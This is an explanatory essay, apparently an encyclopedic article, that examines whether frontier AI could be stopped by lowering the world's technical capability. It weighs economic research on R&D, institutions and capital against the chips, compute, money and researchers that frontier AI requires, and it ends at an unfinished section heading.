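# Could advanced AI be stopped by reducing the world's technical capability?

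## What is the proposal to stop AI by lowering technical capability?

One proposal for stopping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to lower technical capability in every country at once. Technical capability means a society's ability to create and produce new technology, as distinct from buying or using it. Most countries have never developed a leading technology. They import their aircraft, vaccines and computer chips, or make them to foreign designs, and their engineers mostly adapt and maintain what people in a few other countries invented. According to the proposal, if the whole world were as short of capital, educated people and dependable law as most countries are now, nobody could build the most capable AI systems.

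The proposal only makes sense to someone who thinks advanced AI may be dangerous enough to stop. Many people in the field take the danger seriously. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys gives AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity.

No AI policy body appears to have proposed lowering technical capability in general. People have discussed the idea in essays and online forums, often to reject it. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, asked whether slower economic growth would help, which is a milder version of the idea.

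### The argument in five premises

1. Developing new technology takes certain inputs, mainly capital, educated people and the rule of law (laws and contracts that courts enforce predictably, on governments as well as on citizens). Economists' research on growth and innovation bears on this.
2. Most countries have too little of these inputs, and so they develop little. The evidence is the same research, together with figures on where invention takes place.
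3. Frontier AI, the most capable AI of its time, needs the inputs in unusual amounts. What matters here is the cost of building the leading systems and the number of countries where anyone has done it.
4. If the inputs were scarce everywhere, nobody could build frontier AI. Poor or badly governed states that have built advanced weapons count against this, and estimates of how far the world economy would have to shrink indicate how much scarcity it would take.
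5. Some government or group of governments could make the inputs scarce. The record of sanctions, treaties and arms control is the best guide.

The closest published statement of the link between these inputs and invention is *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Like the proposal, the essay holds that innovation requires capital, the rule of law and an educated population, but it adds a high standard of living, some prospect of profit and a culture friendly to new ideas. It ranks the United States ahead of most of Europe and East Asia in most industries, and those regions far ahead of everyone else, but gives no data for the ranking. Contrary to the proposal, it concludes that regulators can stop one industry while the rest of society carries on, as happened with nuclear power.

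Most countries may develop little technology because they lack the inputs, but a world made up entirely of such countries might still develop some. A poor country today can import what richer countries invent, and its best engineers can move there. Both reduce how much it invents at home, and neither would be possible if no rich countries were left.

People would also keep their existing knowledge. AI Impacts points out that copying a technology is much easier than inventing it, because the designs and skills exist and the benefits are clear. Developers have published many methods for building AI, and some have published whole models. Scarcity might therefore prevent the next advance but leave many people able to reproduce existing AI.

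### Frontier AI, training runs and compute

Current AI models are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data, by repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve the model's output. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models.

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. That level rises, so a system that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer did in 2026. Stopping frontier AI therefore means preventing anyone from building models more capable than the best existing ones. It does not require deleting existing models.

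Most of the compute for large training runs comes from specialised chips. One common type, Nvidia's H100, cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 and draws so much power and gives off so much heat that it needs a data centre, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Such chips outperform ordinary processors on AI work by a factor of tens to thousands. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability, can partly make up for weaker hardware.

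A country can have any of three relations to AI, and they are easy to confuse:

- Developing means designing a model and carrying out the training run. It takes researchers and engineers as well as chips.
- Hosting means having the data centres on one's territory. The owner may be a foreign company, and the people who design the models may work on another continent.
- Using means running a finished model or reaching one over the internet. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it.

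The proposal concerns the ability to develop AI, which is different from the ability to use it. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, describes how companies build highly capable AI mainly in the Global North, while its effects are likely to reach every country. A country can have millions of users and large data centres and still be unable to produce a frontier model. A country that lost its ability to develop AI would still have the models already on its computers.

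### General and targeted limits

A general limit would stop AI by reducing the inputs to all technology. Examples include cutting university places, driving away investment and letting courts decay. Each would also slow work on medicines, crops and power stations, which depend on the same people, money and laws.

A targeted limit restricts frontier AI itself or something particular to it. The usual target is chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that a halt would be easier than one might expect because so few companies can make chips, and that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than ten years to replicate the supply chain. AI Impacts similarly argues that at several stages of production, only one company or a handful can do the leading work, so only a few parties would have to cooperate.

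In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But he tied his doubts about watertight bans to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. Frontier AI doesn't fit that description as long as it depends on advanced chips.

A defender of general limits would also point to that dependence. If algorithmic progress let someone train a dangerous model on ordinary computers, chip controls would achieve little, but a shortage of people able to design the model might still prevent it. A general limit does not require anyone to guess correctly which input will remain the bottleneck, but it restricts every other technology as well.

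Some measures that look general would affect only AI. For example, Grace counts a decline in overall AI funding as one way of slowing AI down. This would affect the whole field, including harmless work, but not chemistry or engineering, which could receive the money instead.

### Stopping, delaying, and reducing the number of builders

Limits on AI could stop frontier development, so that nobody ever builds a more capable system, or delay it, so that somebody builds one later. They could also reduce the number of countries able to build such a system without much slowing those that remain. People who discuss these limits often treat evidence for one outcome as evidence for another.

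If algorithmic progress keeps lowering the cost of reaching a given capability at a steady rate, any single cut in resources delays that capability but does not stop it. Suppose the cost halves every year, and a general limit cuts the largest affordable training budget to a tenth and holds it there. A capability that required the whole of the old budget would become affordable again after about 3.3 years, since 2 to the power of 3.3 is roughly 10. A cut to a thousandth would delay it by about ten years, because each further tenfold cut adds only another 3.3 years.

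Algorithmic progress would probably not continue at a steady rate, because it needs researchers and compute. AI Impacts expects it to slow dramatically in a long pause, as capital and talent move to other industries. Under a general limit, those industries would be shrinking too, and there would be fewer trained researchers. To stop AI rather than postpone it, a general limit would have to bring algorithmic research close to zero and keep it there.

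How long it would have to last is uncertain. Most of the global pauses that AI Impacts draws on have lasted about 50 years. The essay treats them as useful evidence about a 100-year pause but much weaker evidence about a 1,000-year one.

A limit that reaches only some countries would most likely reduce the number of AI builders. If incomes and universities declined everywhere except in one rich state, that state could continue alone. With less competition, it might be able to slow down, but nothing would require it to.

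### Technologies that people choose not to build

Grace's essay is the best-known argument that technology is less inevitable than it seems. Grace writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies". People don't make technologies that would be worthless, and they hold back others that would be valuable because of concerns about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing some 500,000 people a year worldwide.

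Grace also describes valuable technologies that came late even though nobody opposed them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 1930, bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces driving it are weaker than most assume.

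She presents the list as her own guesses, and several items are more about slow adoption than a failure to invent. The list is still good evidence against the view that someone will always build whatever is profitable.

Grace's evidence is about people who could have built something and did not, while the proposal to lower technical capability concerns people who cannot build it even if they want to. A government that forbids cloning could reverse itself and have a laboratory at work fairly soon. A country with hardly any biologists would first have to train them, which would take many years. Penicillin comes closest to fitting both cases, since Grace attributes such delays to fairly minor obstacles. But the chemists and laboratories existed throughout the 1930s, and what was missing was a decision to use them.

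Restraint by choice can fail when one capable person disagrees. Grace mentions the scientist in China who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human babies and then went to prison. Without equipment or trained colleagues, he could not have done it. But a society that chooses to decline one technology keeps all the others. If capable countries often turn down valuable technologies, as Grace maintains, the case for making them incapable is weaker.

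### Relinquishment and the technological completion conjecture

The argument over how much technology to give up is older than the current AI industry. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* for "relinquishment", the abandonment of research in dangerous fields such as nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of atoms. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and well-known optimist about technology, replied in *Promise + Peril* (2000) that the real question was how broadly to relinquish. Theodore Kaczynski took the broadest position, calling for the collapse of the entire technological system, and killed three people with bombs in the name of that cause. Joy's proposal was narrower but still covered broad fields of research. Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule that nanotechnologists should not build machines able to copy themselves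 in the natural environment.

Kurzweil rejected the broader kinds for several reasons. He argued that nanotechnology had no single centre to close, because it came out of an industry-wide trend towards smaller parts. He also thought that a country that gave up technological advance would be committing "economic suicide", and that a ban on a broad field would drive the work underground, where less responsible people would continue it. The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* adds that stopping genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would not be feasible without a totalitarian system.

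The objection that AI work would continue underground assumes that the skills and equipment survive the ban. A general limit on technical capability would remove them, so that objection only partly applies. The other two still apply in full, because the limit works by causing economic loss and someone would have to impose that loss on every country.

Bostrom came close to describing a general limit on technical capability when he explained how the whole world might settle into a permanent standstill, which he classed as a catastrophe and a threat to humanity's future. *Existential Risks* observes that many regions have great difficulty building institutions that support high growth, that progress has stopped or reversed in many places, and that progress may be less inevitable than it appears. The proposal starts from nearly the same observations.

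Seven years later, in *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) stated the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, though they may not use them. Bostrom wrote that the conjecture could be false if a technology is physically possible but too hard to develop even with unlimited time, or if people never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continues.

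The conjecture applies only if development efforts continue. A general limit would in effect end them, so the conjecture would then have no implications for AI. A permanent targeted limit could work only if the conjecture is false, because research would have to continue in every other field without ever leading back to AI.

Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that a limit targeted at AI would keep it from being developed. Advances in instruments and understanding in other fields may eventually make a neglected technology so easy to develop that even a tiny effort is enough. For AI, those advances might be faster ordinary computers or a better theory of learning. This is the best argument for preferring a general limit to a targeted one, but it rests on a conjecture that Bostrom himself allowed might not be strictly true. The conjecture also includes no dates, so a targeted limit could hold for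 decades even if the conjecture is true.

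## Why do most countries develop so little technology?

A few countries do most of the world's research and development (R&D), the work of creating new knowledge and turning it into products and processes. The *End of Year Edition* (2025) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and other intellectual property, puts world R&D spending at $2.87 trillion in 2024, in 2015 prices and adjusted for price differences between countries. China spent about $786 billion and the United States $782 billion, together about 55 percent of the total. Japan came third with $186 billion. Sub-Saharan Africa, with about 15 percent of the world's people, accounted for 0.56 percent.

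Countries also differ in how much of their income they spend this way. Israel spends 6.3 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year) and South Korea 5.3 percent. By WIPO's estimate, 72 percent of economies spend less than 1 percent, and 53 percent spend less than half a percent. The regional figures below are UNESCO data for 2023, published in the UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).

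| Region | R&D as a share of GDP | Researchers per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Northern America | 2.55% | 4,358 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 2.42% | 2,100 |
| Australia and New Zealand | about 1.80% | 4,864 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 1.08% | 1,200 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.57% | 668 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 0.55% | 353 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | about 0.38% | 88 |
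| World | 1.92% | 1,486 |

Europe, Northern America and Eastern and South-Eastern Asia account for 89 percent of the world's research spending and employ 82 percent of its researchers. The UN's least developed countries spend about 0.27 percent of GDP on research. Many poor countries rarely report their spending, and WIPO fills the gaps with old figures, so their numbers are rough. But a fiftyfold difference in researchers per person is too large to be the result of bad data.

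Within the leading countries, a small number of firms do much of the work. One hundred companies account for over 40 percent of the world's business spending on R&D, according to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

Patenting is similarly concentrated in a few countries. Inventors filed a record 3.9 million patent applications in 2025, about 85 percent of them from China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany, according to WIPO data reported in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). Applicants in China filed 1.9 million, nearly half the total. That probably overstates China's lead, because many of these applicants seek protection only at home. An international application lets an inventor seek protection in many countries at once. WIPO estimates that inventors filed about 275,900 of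 these in 2025, with 27 percent coming from China and three each from Pakistan, Senegal and Zimbabwe.

The leading countries have changed over time. The United States did 69 percent of the world's R&D in 1960 but less than 30 percent by 2023, according to *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026) by ITIF, an American technology think tank. China's R&D spending rose almost twentyfold between 2000 and 2024, though it is still a middle-income country. It spends a smaller share of GDP on research than the United States does, 2.65 percent against 3.45 percent, but has about four times as many people. Most countries do develop little technology, but a country does not have to be rich per person to develop a great deal. The poorest countries have not followed China's path. Research spending in the countries most in need has stayed at the same share of GDP since 2000, according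 to the OECD's *Science, technology, innovation and capacity building*.

### Why low research spending is a puzzle

Economists would expect poor countries to gain more from research than rich ones. Much R&D is finding, understanding and adapting other people's inventions, and a country far behind the technological frontier (the best technology in use anywhere) has the most left to adapt. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described these "advantages of backwardness" in 1962.

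In rich countries, estimates of the social return to R&D often exceed 40 percent a year. The social return includes the benefit to firms and people other than the one that paid for the research. Griffith and colleagues (2004) found that among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, returns were higher in countries further behind the technological frontier. Extending that trend to low-income countries gives returns well above 100 percent, according to a summary of this research on VoxEU, a site where economists present their work. These estimates seemed to make R&D one of the best uses of a poor government's money.

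The economist William Maloney wrote in the World Bank's *Why don't poor countries do R&D?* that middle-income countries often invest well under 0.5 percent of GDP in R&D, while advanced countries invest 3 percent or more. Poor countries also spend less on technology licences, management methods and training, so a preference for buying technology over inventing it does not fully explain the gap.

Lederman and Maloney, in *Research and development (R&D) and development*, looked for causes in data from many countries. They found that the share of GDP that a country spends on R&D rises with income, and rises faster the richer the country is. They gave four main reasons:

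- Richer countries have deeper financial markets, so firms can borrow for projects that pay off late.
- They protect intellectual property better, so inventors can expect to keep some of the profit.
- Their governments can raise more money.
- Their research institutions are better.

These four factors overlap with the capital and rule of law that the proposal to lower technical capability would restrict. Education is not one of the four, although good research institutions depend on it. Credit remains scarce in poor countries. According to the UN Statistics Division, 18.8 percent of small firms in the least developed countries have a loan or credit line, compared with 32.7 percent worldwide and 61.7 percent in Australia and New Zealand.

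Research may also make a country richer and its financial markets deeper, so a correlation across countries does not show which is the cause. Finland, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan broke the pattern by spending far more on research than other countries at their income level, and Lederman and Maloney judged that the high returns probably justified it.

### How returns to research change with distance from the frontier

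Lederman and Maloney thought that returns on R&D were higher in poorer countries, which makes the low spending there hard to explain. Goni Pacchioni and Maloney (2017), in *Why don't poor countries do R&D?*, proposed that the poorest countries spend little because their returns are low.

They used data on many countries from 1960 to 2010, in five-year periods, and estimated a production function, an equation that relates a country's output to what goes into it. A common equation of this type is:

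growth of output = a + b × growth of physical capital + c × growth of skilled labour + r × (R&D spending ÷ output)

Here r is the rate of return to R&D. If spending an extra 1 percent of output on research raises output by 0.4 percent, r is 40 percent. Economists usually estimate one value of each coefficient for all countries. Goni Pacchioni and Maloney let every coefficient vary with a country's distance from the income frontier, so the return to research could be high at one distance and zero at another.

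The coefficients for physical capital and skilled labour were about the same at every distance, but the return to R&D followed an inverted U. It rose with distance from the richest countries, as Griffith and colleagues had found, peaked at a middle income, and then fell steeply, possibly below zero in the poorest countries. VoxEU puts the peak at about the income of modern Argentina, while Maloney's World Bank post mentions Mexico, Hungary and Malaysia.

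A return below zero would mean the country would have produced more by spending the money on something else. Firms in poor countries would then be making a sound decision by doing little research. A World Bank post on technology adoption concludes that their managers are deciding sensibly and would invest more if they could expect higher returns.

Growth may lead to research spending, and not the reverse. To address this, Goni Pacchioni and Maloney used instruments, which are variables that should affect output only through their effect on research. They chose earlier values of the data and a measure of intellectual property protection. The second may not meet that condition, because a state that protects patents usually enforces other contracts too, and that may raise output directly. The estimates are averages for each distance from the frontier, and they are least certain for the poorest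 countries, which have the least data.

If we read the curve as a forecast, making rich countries poorer to stop AI would at first increase their reason to do research. The return would start to fall only once incomes had dropped past the peak, below those of Argentina or Malaysia.

### Complementary factors and the O-ring model

Goni Pacchioni and Maloney attribute the falling side of the curve to a shortage of complementary factors, which are inputs that make each other more productive. VoxEU gives several examples. A research subsidy achieves little in a country without trained scientists. A good idea from a university is wasted if no local firm is managed well enough to use it. An entrepreneur may have the idea and the skill but be unable to borrow, import a machine or find qualified staff.

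The economist Michael Kremer described an extreme case in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although the shuttle's other parts worked. In his model, making a product takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them reduces the value of the whole product. A step's quality is the average share of the product's value that it preserves, and multiplying the qualities of all the steps gives the share left at the end.

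Suppose a product takes ten steps:

- If workers do each step at 95 percent quality, the product keeps 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 percent, of its full value.
- If they do each step at 80 percent quality, it keeps 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 percent.

Workers who are about a sixth less reliable therefore produce less than a fifth as much value. The loss is greater for more complicated products. If a product takes a hundred steps, 99 percent quality at each step leaves 37 percent of the value, while 95 percent leaves less than 1 percent.

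The model also explains why improving only one input often achieves little. Raising a single step from 80 to 95 percent adds about 9 percentage points to the value of the product if the other nine steps are at 95 percent, but only 2 points if they are at 80 percent. A skilled engineer is therefore worth more among other skilled people, and has good reason to move to where they work.

Kremer's formula fits manufacturing and large engineering projects better than discovery. A laboratory can repeat a failed experiment, and one success may make up for many failures, so mistakes there do not simply multiply. A country with low average worker quality can also put its ten best workers on one project, which is one way a poor state might build nuclear weapons. Averages for the whole economy are then weak evidence of what that project can do.

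Economists disagree about which missing factor matters most. *The Innovation Paradox* (Cirera and Maloney) emphasises managers' ability to run firms well, which is not among the three inputs in the proposal. *Catch me if you learn* (Cerina and Manca) emphasises skilled people. In its model, an additional skilled worker raises growth more the further a country is from the frontier, provided the country is poor enough. Returns to research spending can still be low, because the money is of little use without people to do the research.

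According to VoxEU, countries further from the technological frontier have more problems to solve before innovation pays, and their governments are less able to solve them. If that is right, a country that lost its research capability might take a long time to rebuild it, which supports the idea that a deep enough general limit on technical capability could last.

### Why capital does not flow to poor countries

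Economists had met a similar puzzle before. In *Why Doesn't Capital Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?* (1990), Robert Lucas noted that American workers produced about fifteen times as much as Indian workers. In the standard textbook model, the whole difference comes from Americans having more machines and buildings. Each additional machine adds less than the last, so a machine should have earned far more in India, where machines were scarce. With capital receiving 40 percent of income, the model implies that the return in India was about 58 times the American return (15 to the power of 1.5). Investors should have stopped investing in the United States and sent their money to India, but they did not.

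Lucas first corrected for skill. On one estimate, an American worker was as productive as five Indian workers using the same equipment. Adjusting for this reduces the gap in output per effective worker from fifteenfold to threefold, and the gap in returns from 58-fold to about fivefold. He then considered whether skilled people also make those around them more productive, which could remove the rest of the gap. He also discussed political risk. A lender will not invest where a government may refuse to let the profits leave.

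Goni Pacchioni and Maloney apply the same reasoning to knowledge. Research spending stays low and machines stay scarce in poor countries because they lack the people and institutions that would make these investments profitable. All three inputs in the proposal appear in Lucas's account, and each affects the value of the others. Removing one might therefore damage research more than its share of the cost suggests.

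### Do good institutions cause development?

Capital and education are easier to measure than the rule of law. Researchers have also long disagreed about whether good institutions make countries rich or rich countries can afford good institutions.

In *Why Do Some Countries Produce So Much More Output Per Worker Than Others?* (1999), Robert Hall and Charles Jones compared output per worker in 127 countries. Output per worker in the United States was about 35 times that of Niger. Differences in physical capital explained a factor of about 1.5, and differences in education a factor of about 3. The remaining factor of nearly 8 was productivity, which is how much a country produces with the same capital and schooling. Hall and Jones traced these differences to social infrastructure, meaning whether laws and policies reward people for producing things or for taking them from others.

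To show that institutions affect income, rather than the reverse, Hall and Jones used signs of past Western European influence as instruments, such as distance from the equator and the share of people who speak a European language. But distance from the equator is also correlated with climate and disease, which may affect income directly.

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson used the death rates of European settlers to estimate how institutions affect income. They argued that colonial powers set up states to extract wealth where malaria and yellow fever killed many settlers, while settlers in safer places stayed and built institutions that protected property. Both kinds of institution outlasted colonial rule. Death rates among Europeans centuries ago should have no direct effect on incomes today, so any link between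 the two would have to come through institutions, and the economists found a strong link across 64 former colonies. They estimated that raising Nigeria's institutions to the level of Chile's could in the long run make Nigeria up to seven times richer. The three received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2024.

David Albouy (2012) pointed out that the death rates for 36 of the 64 countries came from other countries, and that the figures mixed soldiers on campaign, who die at higher rates, with soldiers in barracks. After correcting for these problems, he found the link too weak to support the conclusion. Acemoglu and colleagues replied that the link holds if one limits the influence of the most extreme death rates.

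In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), Edward Glaeser and colleagues pointed out that settlers brought their education as well as their laws, so even better data on settler death rates could not separate their effects. They thought education was the more basic cause, and argued that poor countries often grow under dictators who choose good policies, and improve their political institutions later. South Korea, one of the countries with exceptional research spending, grew quickly under military rule. China now leads the world in research spending without courts independent of the ruling party.

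This evidence makes it likely that secure property rights and enforceable contracts help countries develop over the long run. It does not show that research requires law that binds the government, which is part of the proposal's definition. If Glaeser and colleagues are right, letting courts decay would do less to stop research than closing universities would. The colonial evidence also concerns institutions that formed over centuries, so it gives little idea of how quickly a laboratory would close if the courts around it stopped working.

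### How countries use technology they did not develop

Countries that invent little still use much of what others invent. The least developed countries spend about a quarter of a percent of GDP on research, yet 88 percent of their people live within reach of a mobile broadband signal, according to the UN Statistics Division. Newer equipment reaches poorer countries later. 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks, covers 84 percent of people in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income ones.

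These countries get technology from imported machines, foreign companies that open factories, licences, and people who return from studying abroad. David Coe and Elhanan Helpman (1995) tested the role of imports, using data on 22 mostly rich countries. They added up the research of each country's trading partners, weighted by how much the country imported from them, and found that this foreign research was associated with higher productivity at home, especially in countries more open to trade. Wolfgang Keller (1998) then replaced the real trading partners with random ones and got similar results. Foreign research may well raise productivity, but Keller's results leave it unclear whether imports carry the knowledge.

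In a later review, Keller (2004) reported that foreign technology accounts for 90 percent or more of productivity growth in most countries. Buying technology can be sensible for a small country even if it could invent some of its own, because its researchers would add little to what the rest of the world produces.

Using technology well takes skills too. Economists call a country's ability to use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. Fracasso and Vittucci (2012) describe the view that it depends mostly on workers' skills, so that the same foreign knowledge raises productivity more in a country with educated workers. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) traced 15 technologies across 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2013) later found that poor countries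 now get new technologies sooner but use them much less intensively.

Complementary factors can also come from abroad. Goni and Maloney (2014), in an earlier version of their paper, suggest this is why research spending grew so fast in China and India, despite the low returns one would have expected there. Multinational companies brought in the missing factors and did most of the research that led to patents.

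### What a comparison between countries cannot show

All of these studies compare countries in a world where some country is always at the technological frontier. Under the proposal, every country would lose technical capability together, so the studies give little basis for predicting the result.

Goni Pacchioni and Maloney's curve depends on relative income. If every country lost half its income, each would be as far from the leader as before, so the curve would predict no change in the return to research. Something would obviously change, but the study provides no way to estimate it. The rising side of the curve also comes from the gains of catching up with other countries. If all countries were equally poor, none would be ahead, but people could still catch up with the designs and methods left by richer generations.

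The countries that led the world in technology in the past were much poorer than today's leaders. Britain during the Industrial Revolution had a lower income per person than most countries have now, yet British inventors produced the steam locomotive and the power loom. They worked on simpler technologies, and they had more reason to invent because there was no richer country to import better ones from.

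Losing rich countries would also harm poor ones in ways the comparisons don't measure. Poor countries now get laboratory instruments, scientific journals, foreign investment and university places from rich ones, and without these they might invent even less. No study of existing countries can establish whether this effect would outweigh their stronger reason to invent for themselves.

Kremer's model does apply to a general decline, because a product's value in it depends on how well workers do each step, not on how far their country is behind another. If the quality of work fell everywhere, the most complicated products would lose the most value. Of the work described here, this is the best theoretical support for the proposal. But Kremer's percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured how far quality would have to fall before a particular technology became impossible.

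A few large regions have declined as a whole. After Roman rule ended in Britain in the early fifth century, potters across most of the island stopped using the wheel for nearly three hundred years, according to the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). A fairly simple skill can therefore disappear when the economy around it collapses. But potters elsewhere in the former empire kept using the wheel, so people in Britain could eventually relearn it from them.

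## What does it take to build a frontier AI system, and which countries can?

In Kremer's model, poor inputs do the most damage to products that take many steps, and frontier AI is one of the most complicated products. A developer needs tens of billions of dollars, chips that only a few factories can make, as much electricity as a city uses, and specialists whom other companies also want to hire. So far only companies in the United States and China have had all of these, and the Chinese companies still trail. That fits the premise that frontier AI requires unusual amounts of capital, unusual numbers of educated people and unusually dependable law, but many rich, well-educated and well-governed countries still can't build it.

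### What a frontier model costs

People usually quote the cost of the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. *The price of the frontier*, by Dror Poleg, charts estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. By these estimates, the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The estimates cover only electricity and the share of the hardware's useful life that the run uses up.

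Research staff account for much of the cost of developing a model. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49 percent of the cost to research staff, 47 to 67 percent to hardware and only 2 to 6 percent to energy.

Before the final training run, a company carries out many smaller experiments, generates training data and drops methods that don't work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. A competitor that learns from the leader's results can skip much of this exploration, which lowers its costs.

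Spending has since grown a great deal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Part of the money pays for running models for customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

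Developers can't pay for all this out of income. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt connected with Anthropic's expansion. Lenders provide this money because they expect borrowers, landlords and power companies to honour contracts that last for years, so developers' access to capital depends on some form of reliable law.

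### Data centres, power and chips

Researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, and its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts. A mid-sized city such as San Diego uses about as much power. Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a country that took several years to copy Colossus 2 would finish well behind the largest site at that time.

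Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, but $0.9 billion a year to operate. Cheap electricity therefore saves little compared with the price of the equipment. Developers care more about whether a grid can deliver a gigawatt to one place, and how soon.

Chips are harder to obtain than power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes virtually every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia and AMD design, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. The leading makers of this memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. It now accounts for 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components.

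China has money, engineers and electricity, but not enough of these parts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia cost about $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Its computing power is roughly a twentieth of Colossus 2's.

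### Researchers and data

Frontier developers employ few people relative to their revenue. In May 2026 Anthropic's revenue per employee was about $14 million and OpenAI's about $6.5 million, both more than at any other large technology company. These developers need a small group of people with rare experience of very large training runs. A country's universities have to train the people companies choose from, but enrolling more students isn't enough to produce such a group.

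Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, according to Stanford HAI, but neither has a frontier developer. The United States has the most AI researchers and developers in total, though the number moving there each year has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

Access to data varies less between countries than access to the other inputs. Leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of this text comes from the public internet, where a company in Seoul or Paris can collect it too. Developers may run out of the best human-written text between 2026 and 2032, according to one Epoch AI projection cited by Stanford HAI, and they have begun to pay publishers for more. Having to pay for text favors richer companies, whichever country they are in.

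### Where the compute and the models are

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States, about 10 percent to China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18 percent to all other countries. These figures come from customs records and production data in Epoch AI's database.

Many writers say instead that the United States and China hold 90 percent of the world's AI compute. That figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI count of large chip clusters in May 2025, which gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 percent. Estimates for China vary because companies smuggle chips in and rent compute abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates, with a wide margin of error, that China can use about an eighth of the world's AI compute. By any of these estimates, the United States has several times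 as much as China.

Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The five developers with the most compute then were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, all American or American-owned. Google DeepMind is based in London, so Britain has some of the world's best AI researchers, but an American company owns their work and chips.

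The AI Index counts notable models by the country where their developers work. In 2025 the United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea 5. France, Canada, Britain and Hong Kong produced one each. Companies made more than 90 percent of these models. Epoch AI compiles the list and chooses models for influence or historical importance as well as performance, so a country can appear on it without being near the frontier.

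Many governments are funding "sovereign AI" projects to make their countries more self-reliant. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, lists 185 of them in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. CNAS's August update, *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), reports that they cover 67 countries, up from 16 in 2023. Two-fifths of these countries have only one project. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, though the totals include announced plans as well as money already spent.

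Most of the model projects with a disclosed starting point adapt an open-weight model from abroad. More governments are paying for models trained from scratch, but CNAS finds that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre often replaces dependence on an American cloud company with dependence on American hardware.

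### Five countries outside the lead

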